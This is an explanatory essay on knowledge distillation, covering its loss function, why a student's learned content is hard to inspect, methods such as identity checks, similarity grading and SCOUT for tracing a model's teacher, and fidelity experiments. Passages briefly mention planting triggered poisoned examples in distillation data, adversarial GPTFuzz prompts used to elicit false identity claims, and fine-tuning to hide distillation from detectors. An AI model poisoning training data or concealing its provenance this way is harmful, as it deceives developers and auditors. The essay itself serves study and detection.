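# Why it is hard to see what a distilled model learned from its teacher

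## What distillation is and why its result is hard to inspect

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and costly to run. If the training goes well, the smaller student does most of what the teacher does and costs much less to run. Its test score shows that the training worked, but it is much harder to establish which of the teacher's abilities, errors and habits the student now has, and how it acquired them.

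A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Activations are the intermediate numbers the layers compute, which depend on the input as well as the weights. Training starts from an initialisation, a set of weights that may be random or come from an earlier model. It then changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already had general training. Two models share an initialisation when both started from the same weights, as when two developers fine-tune the same base model.

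Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced distillation in 2006 under the name "model compression". Their teacher was an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are more accurate than a single model's but take a lot of computation. According to Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, they passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, collected its scores, and trained one small network on them. The small networks had up to a thousand times fewer parameters and often matched the ensembles in accuracy. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and named it "distillation".

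### The loss, with a worked example

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, a logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the answers. The probabilities the teacher produces at temperature T are the student's soft targets. A bare label, or hard target, assigns a probability of 1 to the right answer and 0 to every other.

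Suppose a teacher produces logits of 6, 4 and 0 for cat, dog and truck from a photograph of a cat. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these logits are 403.4, 54.6 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. At temperature 4, the logits are first divided by 4, giving 1.5, 1 and 0, and the same calculation follows.

| Answer | Bare label | Logit | Soft target, T = 1 | Soft target, T = 4 |
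|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Dog | 0 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

The label records only that the picture shows a cat. The soft targets also include the teacher's relative scores for the wrong answers, which put this cat much closer to a dog than to a truck. The columns for temperatures 1 and 4 contain the same information, since either one determines the gaps between the logits, but the temperature changes how much those gaps count in training. At temperature 1 the truck has a probability of 0.002, and a student could get it wrong by a factor of five with almost no increase in loss. At temperature 4 an error of that size would increase the loss substantially.

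Real classifiers are often far more confident than this one. Hinton and colleagues describe a network that gives one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s, but they hardly affect the loss at temperature 1. At temperature 20, which the same paper used for its digit experiments, the probability of a 3 for the first image would rise to about half that of a 2, and the probability of a 7 to a little over a third.

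The loss combines the label and the soft targets. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

Loss = (1 − a) × CE(label, student at T = 1) + a × KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T)

CE is the cross-entropy with the true label. When the label is "cat", it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to "cat". KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it is the average, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's for each answer. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It penalizes the student heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer to which the teacher gives a high probability,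 and lightly for the opposite mistake. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's weight relative to the label's.

Two imaginary students show what the second term adds. The first reproduces the teacher's logits of 6, 4 and 0. The second produces 6, 0 and 4, which ranks the truck above the dog. Both answer "cat" with probability 0.88 and have a cross-entropy of 0.13 with the label, so the first term is the same for both, and an accuracy test would also score them equally. The divergence at temperature 4 is 0 for the first student and 0.21 for the second.

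Trainers often multiply the second term by T² because the gradients (the signals by which training adjusts the weights) from soft targets shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T². This keeps the balance between the two terms about the same when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues also show that at very high temperatures, if each model's logits average zero, minimising the divergence amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits. Ba and Caruana did something close to this directly. They preferred logits because converting them to probabilities loses information. For example, logits of 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10.

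Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors on a standard set of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The improvement is large, but the baseline was weak because the network trained on labels alone had no regularisation, meaning no technique to keep it from fitting accidents of the training data. Softer targets of almost any kind might have closed part of the gap, so we can't tell from the error counts how much of the improvement came from information specific to the teacher.

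### Three forms of distillation

The procedure above, matching logits or the probabilities computed from them, applies directly to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Each step is therefore a classification with a very large number of possible answers, and the soft target is the teacher's whole distribution at that point in the text. The trainer also has to choose the texts on which to compare the two models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes using either texts that the teacher wrote or texts that the student produces during training. With the student's texts, the teacher's probabilities correct the student in situations that it actually reaches.

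Another form of distillation matches internal features. The loss also compares activations inside the two networks, such as the hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The trainer must decide which student layer corresponds to which teacher layer, even though the networks may differ in the number and width of their layers. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes this matching as often complex and specific to the architecture, and counts the relative simplicity of logit matching as an advantage. Unlike the other forms, though, feature matching puts some constraint on the student's internals.

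The form of distillation now common for language models needs neither logits nor activations. The trainer sends prompts to the teacher, stores its completions (the texts it writes in reply), and fine-tunes the student to predict those texts token by token. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), for example, the students trained on 4,000 teacher responses and had no access to the teacher's weights, logits, hidden states, gradients or training data. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for black-box teachers, and names GPT-5 and Claude as teachers whose interfaces give access only to generated text. According to *KDFP* (2026), two early open chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, were trained this way.

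Text carries much less information than a full set of probabilities. If the teacher's next word were "cat", "dog" or "truck" with the probabilities in the example, a completion would contain just one of them, usually "cat". The student would then train on that word as the label, using ordinary cross-entropy loss. With endless samples from the same point in the same text, the word frequencies would reveal the teacher's distribution. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) notes that in this ideal case, training on sampled words (hard supervision) is equivalent to training on the probabilities (soft supervision). But "truck" would come up only about once in 460 draws, and most training sets contain a given passage once. The same paper warns that the two methods can produce different students when data is finite and the student's capacity is limited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to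 Agentic AI* (2026) lists the loss of "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities of wrong answers, as a drawback of working from text alone.

The phrase "distilled from" doesn't specify which teacher outputs the student was trained on. They may be millions of full probability distributions or a few thousand saved replies.

### Why the result is opaque

*On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues, 2024) calls the transfer process opaque, and the first open challenge it lists is identifying what specific knowledge passes from teacher to student. The difficulty has several separate causes, and better tools would remove only some of them.

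One reason the result is hard to inspect is that the loss constrains the student's outputs only on the training inputs. What the student does with other inputs depends on how it generalises, which the training data may not reveal. Hinton and colleagues demonstrated this by removing every image of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. Most of its errors came from the bias for the class 3, a constant added to that class's score, which training had left much too low. When the researchers raised this bias, the student got 98.6% of the threes right, though they chose the size of the correction by its effect on the test set, so that figure somewhat overstates the student's accuracy. Even without the correction, the student's ability to recognise threes could only have come from the small probabilities of "3"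 that the teacher had assigned to images of other digits. Anyone who had judged the student by its training images would have concluded that it could not recognise a 3.

A student's weights do not easily show what it learned, because many settings of them satisfy the same loss. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the outputs. Networks that perform similarly can also differ far more than this. Ba and Caruana trained networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units to mimic an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks for recognising speech sounds. The largest student had an error rate of 20.0%, compared with 18.5% for the ensemble and 19.5% for a single deep convolutional network. A shallow network with about as many parameters, trained on the original labels, had an error rate of 23.6%. A network with one such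 layer cannot be repeating the teacher's computation step by step. Similar error rates do not prove that two networks give the same answers, but the experiment shows that a student can come near a teacher's performance by other internal means.

Hinton and colleagues had made this freedom part of their definition of knowledge. They argued that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the same knowledge could survive a change of form. They proposed treating knowledge as the learned mapping from inputs to outputs instead. This view is sensible for anyone who wants to compress a model, but it leaves an inspector with no particular place in the student to look for the knowledge.

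People may also be unable to read the training signal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the soft targets for a page of 500 tokens amount to 50 million probabilities. Completions are readable, but reading them may not reveal what a student will learn from them. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that collections of machine-written training text are typically too large for anyone to check in full, so an attacker who controls part of the process can plant examples that have no effect until something triggers them. They also report that a student may match its teacher's style but be less factually accurate, and that usually only targeted tests reveal the gap. A teacher could also pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, which is why *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) screens its training text for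 the name of the preferred animal and for associated words.

The evidence needed to inspect a distilled model is often missing. An outsider may have the student's weights but only paid access to the teacher, or no access if the developer has withdrawn that version. The prompts, the completions and the rules for filtering them may never have been public. Most providers forbid the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems, as van Duijn and colleagues note, so a developer who has broken such terms has a reason not to disclose it. Even a developer who documents everything may not know what data a third-party teacher was trained on or how it was aligned.

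### Four questions that often run together

A complete training log would settle whether one model was distilled from another. Without a log, an investigator has to rely on similarities between the models, which are weak evidence when both have trained on much the same public text. Even confirming that distillation took place doesn't show how much the student retained.

The degree to which a student's outputs match its teacher's on inputs outside the training data is usually called fidelity. Accuracy is a poor substitute for it, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may agree on every input, or on as few as 80% of them if they err in different places. Two competent models will also agree on easy inputs even if neither learned from the other, so Mason-Williams and colleagues count only agreement beyond that of control students, trained from the same initialisation without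 the teacher's information. One of their controls keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution. This control frequently produced the largest improvements in accuracy and loss, so a better test score doesn't prove that a student learned anything specific to its teacher.

A student model's average agreement with its teacher can hide what was passed on. A student that agrees with its teacher on 99 prompts out of 100 may have copied or missed the one behaviour that matters to its user. The investigator has to specify in advance which ability, error or preference to look for, and then test for it.

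The phrase "by what mechanism" covers both how the training signal carried something into the student and which internal components now produce it. Researchers disagree about the mechanism even for ordinary gains in accuracy. Some hold that the student acquires real knowledge from the teacher, while others hold that the soft targets mainly act as a form of regularisation.

We know more about some of these points than others in the experiment with the missing 3s. The teacher network is known, and the student clearly learned to recognise a 3. Hinton and colleagues counted the student's errors but did not report how often its answers matched the teacher's. The student must have learned about 3s through the probabilities attached to other digits, but the paper does not identify which of its hidden units recognise them.

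## Estimating from outside how much language models copied one another

In the experiment with the missing 3s, Hinton and colleagues trained both networks themselves. But someone who suspects that one company's chatbot learned from another's can often examine only the two chatbots' answers. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to use such answers to score a model's degree of distillation.

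Lee and colleagues name several obstacles. The distillation process is opaque. There is no benchmark set of models with a known degree of distillation, so investigators have to rely on indirect methods such as comparing outputs. What a student learned may also be in its internal representations without showing up in text that people can interpret. The field also lacks clear definitions, which Lee and colleagues blame on researchers who benefit from distillation and so avoid examining it critically. Their own study doesn't clearly define "degree of distillation" either. The term could mean the share of a model's training text that came from another model, or how alike the two models ended up. Lee and colleagues don't choose between these meanings, and in practice they define the degree by the results of their two measures.

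### Models that give another model's name

The first measure, Identity Consistency Evaluation, relies on an error that careless distillation can cause. If the teacher's completions include sentences such as "I was developed by OpenAI", a student fine-tuned on them may produce the same sentence about itself.

Lee and colleagues wrote 25 questions about a model's developer, location, partners and technology, with versions in other languages. The automated tool GPTFuzz placed the questions inside prompts designed to draw a model away from its usual answers, kept the prompts that worked, and varied them for the next round. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then compared each reply with a statement of the facts, for example that Anthropic developed Claude. The score is the fraction of attempts that produced a contradiction.

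The score has three versions. The loose score counts any contradiction about identity, and the strict score counts only false claims to be another known model. The hard score counts a reply only if it contains identity keywords that the prompt did not supply. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34 on the loose version, 0.25 on the strict and 0.07 on the hard, so the result depends heavily on the rule. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they agreed with 78 to 90% of the judge's positive verdicts under the loose rule and 96 to 100% under the strict one. This confirms that the judge's verdicts match what the models wrote, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote it.

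GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none. About a third of Qwen-Max's replies counted under the strict score involved Claude. In some of these, Qwen-Max used wording close to Claude's to decline to play a role, then called itself Claude. Lee and colleagues conclude that Qwen-Max had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. The matching phrases are decent evidence that Qwen-Max's training data included text from Claude. Showing that Qwen-Max also learned Claude's safety behaviour would require comparing what the two models refuse.

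A low strict score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge's instructions cover only cases where a model claims to be from OpenAI or Anthropic. A student of Gemini that called itself Gemini would score zero.

Instruction tuning is the later training that turns a base model (a raw text predictor) into an assistant. The scores before and after this training raise a bigger problem.

| Model | Strict score, base | Strict score, instruction-tuned |
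|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues take these figures to show that base models are more distilled than aligned ones, and suggest that fine-tuning can make models less alike. A simpler explanation is that instruction tuning taught the models their own names. The tuned Qwen 2.5 7B started from the base model's weights, including whatever those weights had gained from other models' text. Its score was more than 99% lower than the base model's, but nothing suggests that tuning undid any distillation that had occurred. Lee and colleagues also count Llama among the less distilled models based on its tuned version's score, although the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which both scored 0.25.

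Phi-4, a Microsoft model, comes closest in the study to a test with a known answer, because Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT. It did not get the highest identity score. Most of its replies named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, and the judge did not count those. Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft's team had curated the data about the model's identity. This is plausible, and it means a developer can lower the score by editing a small part of the training data.

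The measure can also suggest copying where there was none. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that developers train most language models on public web data, which includes other models' outputs, so a base model can learn to call itself GPT even if nobody queried GPT to train it. They also considered whether their questions had led the models to make things up. Some replies mentioned an invented "PersonGPT", so they asked every model who had developed PersonGPT. Only Llama, Gemini and GPT made up answers. Because of this result, and because references to OpenAI or Claude were rare in most replies, they conclude that misleading prompts can't explain all of the contradictions. They still list the role-playing in some prompts as a limitation.

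### Grading answers for likeness

The second measure, Response Similarity Evaluation, compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. Lee and colleagues gave the same prompts to each test model and to the reference, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompts came from three public collections: ArenaHard for general reasoning, Numina for mathematics and ShareGPT for ordinary requests. A language model then compared each pair of answers for style, logical structure and content, and graded their overall similarity from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar).

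The table shows some of the average grades for models from 2024, alongside two older measures. Two-gram overlap counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share. BERTScore compares words using numerical representations of their meaning, so a synonym counts as a partial match.

| Model | Likeness to GPT-4o (1 to 5) | BERTScore | Two-gram overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.240 | 0.841 | 0.269 |
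| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.838 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.837 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.839 | 0.277 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.880 | 0.787 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.823 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.828 | 0.213 |

Lee and colleagues take the high grades of Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 as a sign of more distillation, in line with the identity scores. Qwen-Max's grade is within 0.07 of the grade for an earlier version of GPT-4o. But the three measures rank the models differently. Llama is the least similar to GPT-4o by likeness grade, while Gemini is the least similar by the other two measures. Phi-4 has the largest two-gram overlap, but its likeness grade is below DeepSeek-V3's. Lee and colleagues think the new grade differs because it also captures the logic of an answer. It may, but without models whose degree of distillation is known, the disagreement could equally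 mean that the new grade is less accurate.

Models can also give similar answers because they learned from the same web data or because they are competent. The mathematics grades suggest competence, since there are only so many sensible ways to solve a school problem. On those prompts, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, which Lee and colleagues consider among the least distilled models, were graded above 4.1. The grades for the other two collections are harder to examine because the preprint's appendix prints the same figures for both, and those figures don't reproduce the published averages.

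To validate the measure, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 on the evaluation data for three epochs (passes through the data) and graded it after each one. The grade rose from 3.554 to 4.222 on ArenaHard, from 4.008 to 4.308 on Numina and from 4.806 to 4.913 on ShareGPT. They conclude that the measure captures distillation, but they tested the student on the material it had trained on, so the rise could be memorisation. Fidelity, as defined earlier, concerns inputs outside the training data. They also report no grade from before the fine-tuning and no control student trained on a different model's answers. After one epoch on the evaluation data, the student's mathematics grade was still below those of Claude and Doubao, so a ranking by likeness would have placed a newly distilled model below two models that supposedly had little distillation.

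The same paper contains the data for a better test, although Lee and colleagues do not make the comparison. DeepSeek trained a series of smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1, so their teacher is known. On the mathematics prompts, the 32B student built on Qwen got 3.770 for likeness to R1 and 3.653 for likeness to OpenAI's o1-preview. The 70B student built on Llama got 3.783 and 3.757. Both students scored higher for likeness to their true teacher, but the 70B student's gap was only 0.03, which is too small to support an accusation. R1's own answers got 4.679 for likeness to o1-preview, so the two possible teachers were already hard to tell apart. Lee and colleagues instead conclude from the R1 series that larger students resemble the teacher more. Among the students built on Qwen, the grade rises steadily from 3.249 at 1.5B parameters to 3.770 at 32B. But larger students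 are also better at mathematics, so the trend reflects ability as well as imitation.

### Whether a classifier can tell student from teacher

Lee and colleagues had no versions of the commercial models from before the suspected distillation, but an experimenter who does the distilling has the original student model. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, from May 2026, Munawar Hasan measured how similar students were to their teachers before and after training on the teachers' answers. He used two teacher-student pairs, each from a single model family. The Qwen 2.5 pair had a teacher with 3 billion parameters and a student with half a billion, and the Llama 3.2 pair had a teacher with 3 billion and a student with 1 billion.

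On 1,000 prompts held out from training, he turned the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and computed their similarity, where 1 is the maximum. During distillation, similarity rose from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen pair and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama pair. Most of the final similarity existed before distillation, and some of it may come from the models in each pair belonging to the same family. A reader who saw only the 0.862 could easily credit all of it to distillation.

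Hasan argues that similarity is the wrong thing to measure anyway, because two answers can mean the same and still differ in format, caution or willingness to refuse. He borrows a game from cryptography. A challenger secretly picks the teacher or the student with equal probability, and an adversary sends it prompts, reads the replies and guesses which model wrote them:

Advantage = | probability of a correct guess − 1/2 |

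The student counts as indistinguishable from the teacher if no adversary in a stated class can tell the two apart with an advantage above a chosen limit ε. The definition also fixes the distribution of prompts, the number of queries and the computing budget, because a stronger adversary, or one using different prompts, might still tell them apart.

Hasan trained classifiers as adversaries, built on two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each classifier read a prompt with one answer and predicted whether the teacher or the student had written the answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

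| Classifier | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.778 | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.545 |
| RoBERTa | 0.584 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.499 |

DistilBERT could still distinguish the distilled Qwen student from its teacher, but not reliably. Its accuracy was 0.598, an advantage of 0.098 over chance. Its advantage was smaller for Llama, where RoBERTa had none. RoBERTa's results for Qwen are hard to interpret because they varied a lot between training runs.

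Hasan also tried an adversary that saw the teacher's and the student's answers side by side. A small Llama model judged the Qwen pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and he kept only the prompts on which it chose the same answer both times. Its accuracy on those prompts fell from 65.8% before distillation to 58.1% after. After distillation, it was consistent on only 53% of the prompts, while random choices would be consistent on 50%. The remaining differences appeared mainly in formatting, technical questions, coding, and prompts with typos or mixed instructions.

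None of these adversaries was strong, so a better classifier might find differences that their near-chance results missed. Important differences can also remain even when a classifier scores near chance. When Hasan raised the number of teacher answers used for the Qwen student from 500 to 4,000, embedding similarity rose from 0.834 to 0.863, but agreement on whether to refuse rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%.

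### Tracing a student to its teacher

If a student's answers become hard to tell from its teacher's, they may also reveal which model the teacher was. Interest in this grew in early 2026, when AI companies complained publicly about unauthorised distillation. OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, and Anthropic published a post on detecting "distillation attacks" on 23 February. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites both as reports of attempts to collect model outputs to train competitors. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds press reports that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, and that Google had described an attempt to clone Gemini with more than 100,000 prompts. The companies look for such campaigns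 in their own records, such as request metadata and IP addresses. Outsiders don't have these records, which in any case don't show whether a particular released model trained on the answers.

An earlier study, *Who Taught You That?* (2025), found that neither similarity between outputs nor perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, was enough to identify the teacher. Patterns in the order of parts of speech worked better, with accuracy well above the one in five expected by chance. But the researchers saw considerable room for improvement and were unsure how useful this accuracy would be in practice.

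Rawat and colleagues use an earlier version of the suspected student as a baseline. They collect answers from each candidate teacher, and compute how well the student and the earlier version predict that text:

Score = (earlier version's average loss per token) − (student's average loss per token)

Suppose the student's loss on teacher A's answers is 0.9, down from 1.2 in the earlier version, and its loss on teacher B's answers is 0.75, down from 0.8. The student predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes plainer text, but the method picks A because the loss fell by 0.3 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's.

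To test this, they fine-tuned small models, each on about a thousand answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B or GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the 19 students that improved at mathematics. Their method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using the student's loss alone, without the earlier version, identified the teacher of only two. Text similarity, the idea behind Lee and colleagues' second measure, worked well for Llama's students but failed to identify the teacher for all six of GPT-OSS-120B's. Their method also identified R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have trained on R1's outputs.

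That success depended on R1's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. When Rawat and colleagues used only the final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Many commercial reasoning models show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so the method is weakest for some of the teachers whose owners have complained.

Picking the best match from a list is also easier than deciding whether the teacher is on the list. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues required the top candidate to lead the runner-up by more than a threshold. They set the threshold on some students and tested it on others, sometimes removing the true teacher from the list. The method was right in 63 of 76 cases when the threshold had been set using other students of the same teacher, and in 46 of 76 when it had been set using only students of other teachers. In the second setting, it wrongly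 identified a substitute as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. A real investigation may well involve a teacher for which no one has calibrated a threshold.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with undisclosed training histories. R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and OpenAI's o1 was among the best matches for R1. The researchers call these results preliminary, because the candidates may have trained on one another's outputs. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, so the finding linking R1 to o1 in particular deserves independent replication.

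Jang and colleagues dropped the need for an earlier version and for token probabilities. Their method, SCOUT, needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags, so that "let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. The average counts over many answers form a profile of each candidate teacher. SCOUT discards the patterns that all candidates use about equally and measures the distance from the student's answers to each profile. Then it corrects for candidates whose style is close to everyone's:

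Score = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

A student might be at distance 0.30 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B. If the other candidates average 0.32 from A with a spread of 0.02, A scores −1. If they average 0.50 from B with a spread of 0.05, B scores −3. B is then the better match, even though A is nearer.

Jang and colleagues compared SCOUT with the two earlier methods on two groups of 19 students, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation. The table shows how often each method identified the true teacher, and how often it named another model after the researchers removed the true teacher from the list.

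| Method | Teacher found, mathematics | Teacher found, conversation | False accusations, mathematics | False accusations, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Taught You That?* | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues | 11 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues | 18 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

SCOUT missed one teacher in the first group and four in the second. It produced no false positives in 19 cases, which is encouraging, but that result is still compatible with an actual rate of about 15%. Even that figure treats the students as independent, which is doubtful because they came from only four base models.

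The researchers then tested twelve public models that other developers had made by training R1's distilled students further, mostly with reinforcement learning. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on both mathematical and conversational prompts. When Rawat and colleagues' method used the model from before distillation as its baseline, it also identified R1 for all twelve on mathematical prompts, but for at most four on conversational ones. With a baseline from after distillation, it identified R1 for at most three, because the comparison then showed only the later training. Since R1 was the correct answer for all twelve, the test shows that R1's style survives further training but leaves open whether other teachers' styles do. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) offers some support for a broader effect. Its attribution method, ATLAS, assigned two students of GPT to the GPT family,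 although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

The patterns SCOUT relies on are often trivial. Llama 3.3 70B tends to put headings such as "Step 2" in its solutions, and Qwen 3 8B often writes "let me". A student that shares one of these habits with a teacher probably trained on that teacher's text, but it might have learned the teacher's mathematics well, badly or not at all.

Jang and colleagues warn against treating a match as conclusive. Accuracy drops sharply when the candidate list includes close relatives of the teacher, and the investigator has to decide which models to list. In some of their experiments, none of the methods they tried could identify the original teacher after further fine-tuning on another source. A developer could do this deliberately to hide distillation, so they also caution that failing to detect a teacher does not show that the developer never used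 one.

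## How closely a student copies its teacher's outputs

Researchers who train both the teacher and the student can measure fidelity, or how much of the teacher's behaviour the student copied, by giving both models the same new inputs and comparing their outputs. The student's accuracy only limits how high or low its fidelity could be. Methods such as SCOUT can identify a student's likely teacher, but they don't measure fidelity.

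Suppose two image classifiers each label 80 of 100 test images correctly. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 20 images, they agree on all 100. If they fail on the same 20 images but choose different wrong answers, they agree on 80. If they never fail on the same image, they agree only on the 60 that both get right. In general, two classifiers with accuracies p and q agree on a fraction of inputs between p + q − 1 and 1 − |p − q|.

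Because of these limits, a more accurate student tends to agree more with a good teacher, whether or not it learned from that teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) consider three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%. The researchers therefore trained control students with the same procedure but a different teacher, and measured how often these students agreed with the original teacher.

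### Students that could have matched their teachers

Stanton and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity to do so. They measured top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs on which teacher and student give the same most likely answer, and average KL divergence, which also reflects differences in the probabilities of the other answers. They left the true labels out of the loss, so the student's only target was the teacher's output. Many of the experiments used self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could therefore match it exactly by having the same weights.

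Self-distillation worked as expected with LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The teacher trained on only 200 digits and was about 85% accurate. The students trained on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 more images of handwriting. With enough images, teacher and student agreed on more than 99% of the test digits.

The results were much worse with ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Agreement stayed below 80% even with 50,000 synthetic images added. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as agreement rose. A perfect copy would repeat all of the teacher's errors, so a student can be more accurate than its teacher only if their outputs differ.

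The researchers found similar gaps on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and on IMDB film reviews, which the networks classified as positive or negative. The student was always a single network of the same type as those in the teacher.

| Data | Networks in teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
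| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

These figures have no control. On CIFAR-100, the researchers did train control students, which learned from a different teacher. These often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of an 85% agreement may therefore be due only to both models being good at the same task.

Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause. Lack of capacity can't explain the failures in self-distillation, and students deeper than the teacher's networks gained at most 2 or 3 points of agreement. The problem also wasn't specific to one architecture, since VGG networks, an older design, reached no more than 85% agreement on CIFAR-100.

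The training images might have been too few or too similar to determine the student's answers on other images. To test this, the researchers tried rotated, recoloured, blended and synthetic images. The best method, blending pairs of images, reached 86% agreement with a teacher of five networks, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops at the same temperature of 4. The researchers also split CIFAR-100 in half, trained the teacher on one half and gave some students only the other, so that those students learned from the teacher's answers on images it had not seen in training. This raised fidelity a little, but the best agreement was only about 85%.

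The remaining explanation was optimisation, the process of finding weights that minimise the loss. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used in their own training. With 50,000 synthetic images, agreement on the training set was 95%, and with three kinds of distortion combined it was 60%. To study this, the researchers distilled ResNet-20, a smaller network, into a copy of itself. Agreement on the training images was 79.0% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Next, they started the student partway between random weights and the weights of the trained teacher:

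starting weights = λ × teacher's final weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student reached a poor solution. At 0.375, its agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. Stanton and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation, because a matching solution existed but training did not find it when the student started far from the teacher's trained weights. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights did not improve agreement on test images, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights, although the two networks' activations became slightly more alike.

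This is good evidence about ResNet-20, but optimisation can't be the whole explanation. With ordinary flips and crops, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images and still disagreed with them on more than 15% of test images. Optimisation had succeeded in that case, but the training data didn't determine the student's answers on other images. The researchers describe a trade-off, since more varied images constrain the student better but also make the teacher harder to match.

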